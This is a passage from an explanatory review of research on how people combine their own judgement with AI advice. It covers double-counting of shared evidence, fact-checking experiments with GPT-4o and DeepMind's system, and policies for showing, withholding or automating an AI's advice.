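| Base-rate neglect | Yes | Even prior odds | Errors even when the AI's advice is the only evidence |

The overlap between the person's evidence and the AI's provides the clearest test of whether correlation neglect causes the harm. Amin and colleagues show that correlation neglect does no harm when the person and the AI share no evidence, so any harm in that case has another cause. A drop in the usefulness of advice as overlap rises is not enough to show correlation neglect, because the advice would also become less useful to a Bayes-rational person. The weight that people give the AI is more informative, because it changes with the overlap only if they account for it.

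Reduced effort can look like double-counting if an experimenter records only the final answers. In Kong and colleagues' model, a person with a capability of 1 who works alone is right 76.0% of the time. If they expect advice from an AI with a capability of 0.5 and therefore gather only 30% of their usual evidence, they are right only 73.6% of the time, even when their evidence doesn't overlap with the AI's and they use the advice ideally. To detect reduced effort, an experimenter can ask for people's own judgements before showing them the advice, and compare these with the judgements of people who don't expect advice. Time is a less reliable sign, because reading the advice takes time too. The radiologists took about 4% longer with the AI, which isn't evidence of reduced effort but doesn't rule it out.

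Higher confidence can also have causes other than double-counting. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, but participants did not record their own answers first, so the increase could come from agreement with the chatbot or simply from trust in it. Evidence of double-counting would be that people's confidence rises more than their accuracy justifies specifically when they and the chatbot agree. The people who judged ages from photographs showed no such rise when they already held a strong view.

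Practice should help people whose expectations are out of date, as it seems to have done in the game with Marvin. It is less clear that practice stops double-counting, which persisted among the traders in Bonn.

None of these experiments on AI advice set the amount of shared evidence directly. Dell’Acqua varied the AI's accuracy, Bansal and colleagues its pattern of mistakes, Bhattacharya and colleagues its accuracy and whether people knew that accuracy, and Shaw and Nave whether each answer was right. Kong and colleagues estimated the overlap for two existing chatbots. Agarwal and colleagues gave some radiologists a clinical history that the AI never saw, which added to the radiologists' own evidence but didn't change how much of the AI's evidence they already had. Enke and Zimmermann compared people who received reports with and without a shared source, but those reports came from simple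 simulated computers rather than an AI whose workings people could only guess at.

A direct test could use one AI and vary what the human sees. Suppose the AI uses only laboratory results. One group of doctors sees the same results, and another sees equally informative notes from a physical examination. The AI has the same accuracy, description and mistakes in both groups, so misplaced trust and broken expectations should affect them about equally. If doctors ignore the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own, both groups will give the AI the same weight, but only the first will become too confident when it agrees with them.

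## Fact-checkers and the choice to show, withhold or automate

An organisation that introduces an AI has to decide which cases the AI should settle alone, and whether people should see its advice on the others. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) proposes a method for making these choices and tests it on fact-checkers.

Participants recruited through Prolific judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and about 65% of them were. For each statement, they saw GPT-4o's probability that it was true, a link to a Google search, and a slider for entering their own probability. The researchers had adjusted GPT-4o's probabilities so that, for instance, 70% of the statements it rated at 70% were true. Participants could look things up online, but GPT-4o had no internet access. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance of winning $20,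 and they learned the right answer after each statement.

### Choosing a policy from one curve

The method relies on a single function, V(x), the share of cases people get right when the AI gives x as the probability of "true".

1. Show people the AI's probability in every case, and record how often they are right at each value of x. In the first experiment, 1,501 participants judged 30 statements each.
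2. Compare V(x) with the accuracy of the AI alone, which is x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Let the AI decide wherever it does better.
3. For the remaining cases, check whether the curve bends upwards. If it does, people should see the exact probability, because someone who hears "40%" for half the cases and "60%" for the other half will do at least as well as someone who hears "50%" for all of them.
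4. Use the same curve to predict the results of policies that nobody has tried. If people know only that 57% of a group of statements are true, their predicted accuracy is V(0.57).

Participants were less accurate than the AI alone when its probability was below 33% or above 69%. When its probability was 50%, the AI was no better than a coin toss, but participants were right 62% of the time. The curve of participants' accuracy against the AI's probability bent upwards, so the best policy was to let the AI decide when it was confident and to show people its probability for the rest.

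### How the policies compared

In the second experiment, 2,000 new participants judged eight statements under each of five policies. The times are averages over all statements, counting zero seconds for those the AI decided.

| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | No AI probability | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People | AI's exact probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
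| People | One of three probability levels | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | No AI probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | AI's exact probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

GPT-4o alone was right 73.3% of the time. Letting it decide the cases it was confident about raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points compared with showing people its probability for every case. Also showing people its probability for the uncertain cases added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance.

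On average, the advice did not make the participants' decisions worse. When they had to decide every case, seeing the AI's probability raised their accuracy by more than three percentage points. Uncertain predictions barely changed their accuracy, whereas similar predictions made the radiologists less accurate. One possible reason is that the radiologists and their AI read the same image, while the fact-checkers could find evidence that GPT-4o lacked. But the two groups also differed in expertise and in how they used the AI.

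Seeing the AI's probability made participants work slightly less. They consulted outside sources for 63% of statements instead of 69%. They also spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated certain to be true than on those it rated 50% likely to be true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the reduced effort lowered the accuracy of people's own judgements by only 0.1 points overall, but by 2.7 points for statements the AI rated less than 25% likely to be true.

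### Overconfidence, not double-counting

The participants mainly erred by overestimating their own evidence. When they said a statement was definitely false, it was true 29% of the time. In a simple model of their answers, they gave their own evidence a weight of 1.6 and the AI's a weight of 0.8, so they treated odds of 4 to 1 from their own evidence as about 9 to 1, and the same odds from the AI as about 3 to 1. Correcting their overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their response to the AI would have raised it by only 0.1.

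Double-counting cannot explain this. Agarwal and colleagues found that treating the two sources as independent gave almost the same results as the Bayes-rational rule for this task, so there was little shared evidence to count twice. The correlation between people's unaided probabilities and the AI's was only 0.20 among false statements and 0.13 among true ones.

### Why shared evidence breaks the method

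The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability the AI gives them, not on which cases produce that probability. This assumption can hold even if people weigh evidence badly, but Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that it typically fails when the person and the AI share evidence. Amin and colleagues point out that their own model addresses this case.

Suppose a person and an AI have identical evidence. For one group of statements, the evidence is evenly balanced, so the AI says 50% and the person is right half the time. For another group, the evidence settles whether each statement is true, and half are. If the AI reveals only that half of this group are true, it again gives a probability of 50%, but the person is now always right. V(0.5), the person's accuracy when the AI gives 50%, would therefore have to be both 50% and 100%.

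This makes the method unreliable for deciding when to withhold advice. It measures people's accuracy when they see the AI's probability and uses that to predict their accuracy without it. If the cases that are easy for the AI are also easy for people, the prediction will be too low. This happened on a small scale in the experiment, where people without the AI were right 68.9% of the time, compared with a predicted 67.3%. With more overlap between the easy cases, the same error could lead an organisation to show advice that people would do better without.

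A curve measured with one AI may not hold for another either. In the yes-or-no model, suppose a person and an AI each have a capability of 1, and the AI's estimate is 50%. The person then has to rely on their own evidence. They are right 76.0% of the time if they share no evidence with the AI, but only 56.4% of the time if the overlap is 0.9, because most of their evidence is the same balanced evidence that led to the AI's 50% estimate.

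Agarwal and colleagues used their curve to predict results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, which was right on 86.4% of statements when it could search the web. They predict that the best policy would give people 14% of the statements and be only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than Sol alone. They also predict that people would be right 83.0% of the time if they decided every statement with Sol's probabilities in view. But unlike GPT-4o, Sol can read the same web pages that participants look up. If this increases the overlap between Sol's evidence and theirs, people may add even less accuracy than predicted.

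### Showing evidence or a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested different ways of presenting an AI's work to fact-checkers. The AI checked 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. It made up to 50 attempts at each sentence, each time searching the web, selecting quotations, explaining its reasoning and giving a verdict. Its confidence was the share of attempts that agreed with the most common verdict.

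The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the raters 71.3%. Giving those sentences to the raters raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences, so this result may slightly overstate the gain.

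They then gave separate groups of raters nine different forms of help with the difficult sentences. Only one clearly improved accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. It showed the search results and selected quotations, but not the AI's reasoning or verdict.

Raters who saw the evidence, the reasoning and the verdict were right 86% of the time when the verdict was correct. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters, so they had no clear advantage overall. Raters who saw only the evidence were right 79.3% of the time when the hidden verdict was correct, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When it was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time and unaided raters 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. These percentages imply an unaided average of about 67% rather than 69.3%, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

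When several raters saw the evidence and voted, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy. Practice may explain part of this improvement, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, individual raters without help were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. For these practised raters, seeing the evidence no longer improved accuracy on the difficult sentences, those for which the AI was unsure. Seeing everything, including the verdict and the AI's confidence, made them significantly less accurate on these sentences than working alone, which is impairment in the strict sense.

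Jain and colleagues interpret the harm as over-reliance, which they measure by whether a wrong AI verdict makes raters less accurate than they are without help. Double-counting could also produce this pattern, because a rater who reads the quotations and then treats a verdict based on them as further support counts the same evidence twice. But raters who saw only the verdict and the AI's confidence also over-relied on it, so they may simply have deferred to the AI. The study did not measure how much of the AI's evidence the raters had already found, so its results cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

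### What a wrong guess about overlap costs

Remedies for double-counting can make decisions worse if the overlap is smaller than expected. Suppose, in the yes-or-no model, that a person with a capability of 1 takes an AI's evidence at face value, ignoring the overlap. The prior odds are even and the AI has a capability of 0.5, so it is right 69.1% of the time on its own. The table shows the person's accuracy if an organisation believes the overlap is 0.9 and acts on that belief.

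| What the organisation does | If the overlap is 0.9 | If the overlap is really 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the advice unchanged | 75.3% | 78.5% |
| Withholds the advice | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| Teaches the person to allow for an overlap of 0.9 | 76.1% | 77.2% |
| Removes the supposedly shared 90% of evidence from the AI | 76.6% | 76.6% |

These remedies gain at most 1.3 points if the organisation is right about the overlap, and lose up to 2.5 if it is wrong. The organisation would have to be almost 80% sure that the overlap was 0.9 rather than 0.3 to justify withholding this AI's advice. Double-counting can do more harm when one answer is much more likely beforehand, so the case for acting may be stronger then.

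### Withholding or changing the advice

Kong and colleagues recommend withholding an AI's advice in the impairment region, showing it in the complementarity region and letting the AI decide in the automation region. To apply this rule, an organisation needs to know the overlap, how capable the person and the AI are, and how much the person trusts the AI.

It could instead test directly how people decide with and without advice. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) let an algorithm send no recommendation, and use an online hiring task to compare ways of choosing what to recommend. Such a test captures the effects of overlap without anyone having to measure the overlap itself, but some people have to work without advice while it runs. The result can also go out of date, as it did when the DeepMind raters became more skilled.

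An organisation needs one kind of data or the other because no rule that genuinely combines the two parties' judgements is safe without it, as Peng and colleagues prove. Even with good data, combining the judgements may help little. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, and a simple combination of their judgements scored just 0.4 points higher than the AI alone.

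Another option is to make the advice less detailed. Agarwal and colleagues describe an experiment by Dreyfuss and Hoong in which the AI had all of the participants' evidence and more. Participants did better with a simple recommendation than with the AI's exact probability, although the AI alone would have done better still. The fact-checkers, by contrast, did about as well with three levels as with exact probabilities, which suggests that the best form of advice may depend on how much the AI's evidence overlaps with the person's.

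Exaggerating the AI's confidence is riskier. A designer might tell the fact-checkers 100% whenever the true probability was at least 75%, and 0% whenever it was at most 32%. Agarwal and colleagues predict that this would raise accuracy from 73.5% to 74.7% if they kept responding as before, but lower it to 73.3% once the fact-checkers learned what the numbers meant.

### Training an AI on what people miss

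Kong and colleagues prove that, for an AI of fixed capability, a larger overlap makes a person who neglects it less accurate. They therefore suggest training AI on what people miss, as Moehring also suggested in the interview with Krass. In the yes-or-no model, an AI as accurate as the person but with an overlap of 0.9 raised the person's accuracy only from 76.0% to 76.6%. An AI that is right 69.1% of the time but shares no evidence with the person would raise it to 80.7%.

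Of these remedies, only this one could make the advice much more valuable instead of just limiting the harm. But the AI has to learn something new. In the last row of the table, where shared evidence is removed and not replaced, the AI adds almost nothing.

Developers would need to know which evidence people use, not just what they could see. If an AI ignores part of an X-ray because radiologists are supposed to check it, and a tired radiologist skips it, nobody uses that evidence. The right training also depends on the user's expertise. An AI designed to complement people may do badly if the organisation later lets it decide alone. Kong and colleagues derive the benefit from their model but do not test such an AI with people.

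### Telling people what the AI used

When people know something an AI doesn't, they may not adjust its advice to account for it. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong call one form of this error naive advice weighting in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*. They hypothesise that people average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weight in every case, even when they have valuable information the algorithm lacks.

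Suppose an algorithm predicts sales of 100 for each of two products. A manager knows that a promotion that the algorithm does not account for will add 40 sales of the first product, and so predicts 140. For the second, the manager has only a rough guess of 80. Averaging the two predictions equally gives 120 for the first product and 90 for the second, while the better answers are 140 and 100. The manager gives the algorithm too much weight for the first product and too little for the second, so telling the manager to trust it more in general, or less, would not fix both.

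This mistake differs from double-counting because the manager can make it even if the two predictions share no evidence. But in both cases, the person weights the predictions in a way that doesn't reflect the information behind each one. A list of the algorithm's inputs could help with both problems.

*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast to account for information it did not use, instead of asking them for a forecast. The paper proves, in simplified models, that this leads to more accurate predictions when human judgements contain random error. This approach could also prevent double-counting, because people would contribute only information the algorithm had not used.

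The answer depends on how well the person knows what the algorithm used. If the algorithm had already included the promotion and predicted 140, a manager who did not know this would raise the forecast to 180, counting the promotion's whole effect twice, which is worse than averaging. Even a language model's developer may not be able to list the evidence behind an answer. DeepMind's display of quotations is a practical substitute, but it shows what the AI found, not how much each source affected its verdict.

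### Teaching people to allow for overlap

Some evidence suggests that people can learn to allow for overlap. A hint removed most of the neglect in the Bonn experiment, and investors in *How to Alleviate Correlation Neglect in Investment Decisions* responded better to correlation after sampling returns. Similar training for AI advice could show people many past cases, each with their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct answer.

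Such training needs cases with known answers, and what people learn may not carry over to other tasks. Overlap in ChatBench seemed to vary by subject, so someone who learned to discount agreement in mathematics might do so too much on moral questions. As the table shows, correcting for overlap that isn't there can be worse than making no correction.

It also matters whether neglecting shared evidence is the main problem. Teaching the fact-checkers about it would not have helped much, because they shared little evidence with GPT-4o. They needed to learn how often they were wrong when they felt certain.

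### Adapting the help to the user

An AI system could also learn from experience what kind of help works for whom. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person. The system could offer no help, an explanation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a recommendation on request.

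They first collected decisions from 142 people who received these forms of help at random. The system learned from these data which form to use in each of 64 situations, defined by the topic, the user's skill, how much the user enjoyed demanding thinking, and whether the AI was right. In two further experiments with 316 and 964 participants, people were significantly more accurate with the system trained for accuracy than with any other type of support. The system trained to help people learn produced more learning than the accuracy-trained system only in the first experiment, and only among people who enjoyed demanding thinking less.

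The accuracy result depends on information that no real system would have. According to a news article from Harvard's engineering school, the system takes the AI's confidence into account. But in Buçinca and colleagues' experiments, this input recorded whether the AI's answer was correct, a simplification they call unrealistic.

Withholding an AI's wrong recommendations can make people much more accurate. Suppose an AI is wrong on 29 questions out of 100, close to the rate in these experiments, and a person who is right 60% of the time alone accepts any recommendation they see. If they see every recommendation, they get 71 questions right. If the system withholds only the 29 wrong ones, they get 88 right. If it withholds 29 at random, they get 68. Using a real confidence score to decide what to withhold would give a result somewhere in between, so the experiments do not show how much adaptive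 help would achieve in practice.

A system that adapts its help can learn from results without estimating the overlap in evidence between the AI and the user. But it can adjust for that overlap only if something it observes, such as the topic or the user's skill, varies with the overlap. If an upgrade gives the AI more of the user's evidence, the system may keep showing advice that has become redundant until it has enough new results to learn from.
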